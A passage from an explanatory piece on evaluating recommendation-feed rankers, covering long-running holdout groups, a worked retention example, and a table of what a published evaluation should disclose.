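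Long-running control groups, or holdouts, like the one Twitter kept on its old feed, can reveal harm that would look like success in a short test. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) analyses this problem mathematically. Suppose 100 casual and 100 loyal users join an app every month. Each month, 20% of existing casual users and 90% of loyal ones stay. A new ranker changes these rates to 50% and 88%.

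| Time since the change | Casual users | Loyal users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 125 | 1,000 | 1,125 |
| 1 month | 163 | 980 | 1,143 |
| 4 months | 195 | 933 | 1,129 |
| 5 months | 198 | 921 | 1,119 |
| 12 months | 200 | 869 | 1,069 |
| Eventually | 200 | 833 | 1,033 |

The loss of loyal users builds up more slowly than the gain in casual users, so a four-month test would still favour the new ranker, even though the app would eventually lose 8% of its users by adopting it.

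Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout*, a blog post from a company that sells testing software, describes Facebook teams that kept 1% to 5% of users as a control group, or holdout, for six months and then replaced it with a new one. In *Better Feeds* (2025), an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) proposes requiring platforms to continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and have an independent party audit them.

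A serious weakness of holdouts, as of ordinary A/B tests, is that the control group also sees whatever publishers make in response to the main ranker. A holdout would therefore probably have missed much of the change the Polish party described.

### What a published evaluation must disclose

An outsider who reads only that B beat A by 0.64 to 0.55 cannot tell whether the choice was reasonable. With the separate scores and the weights, the same reader can work out the 54% threshold and disagree with the panel on specific grounds. A published evaluation should include at least the following:

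| Disclosure | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The dated specification and all later changes | Whether anyone chose the measures after seeing the results |
| The groups consulted, the people who decided and any objections | Whose interests the evaluation left out |
| The baseline, the versions of the ranker and the dates | Whether the comparison fits the decision |
| Results for every planned measure, with actual values, intervals and subgroups | Whether the report omits bad results or hides them in an average |
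| Scales, weights, guardrails and margins | Whether other reasonable choices would reverse the decision |
| Recruitment, dropout and classifier error rates | Whether the figures could be wrong, and in which direction |
| The measures that determine the product team's rewards | Which figures staff had a reason to raise |
| Results from long-running control groups | Whether early gains lasted |

Burke and colleagues ask researchers to report how they identified and consulted stakeholders and how that process led to their metrics. KGI recommends that platforms publish the input data and weights their rankers use, the metrics they use to measure long-term value and to judge product teams, and the total harm to groups at particular risk.

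Publishing a measure can make it easier to game. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) acknowledges this but points out that a description of a system without its metrics is likely to be seriously incomplete. The evaluator can publish the formulas and past quiz questions but keep the next round's secret. Exposure records are harder to share because they reveal what individuals read. Approved researchers could run their own calculations on the records in a secure system and publish only the totals.
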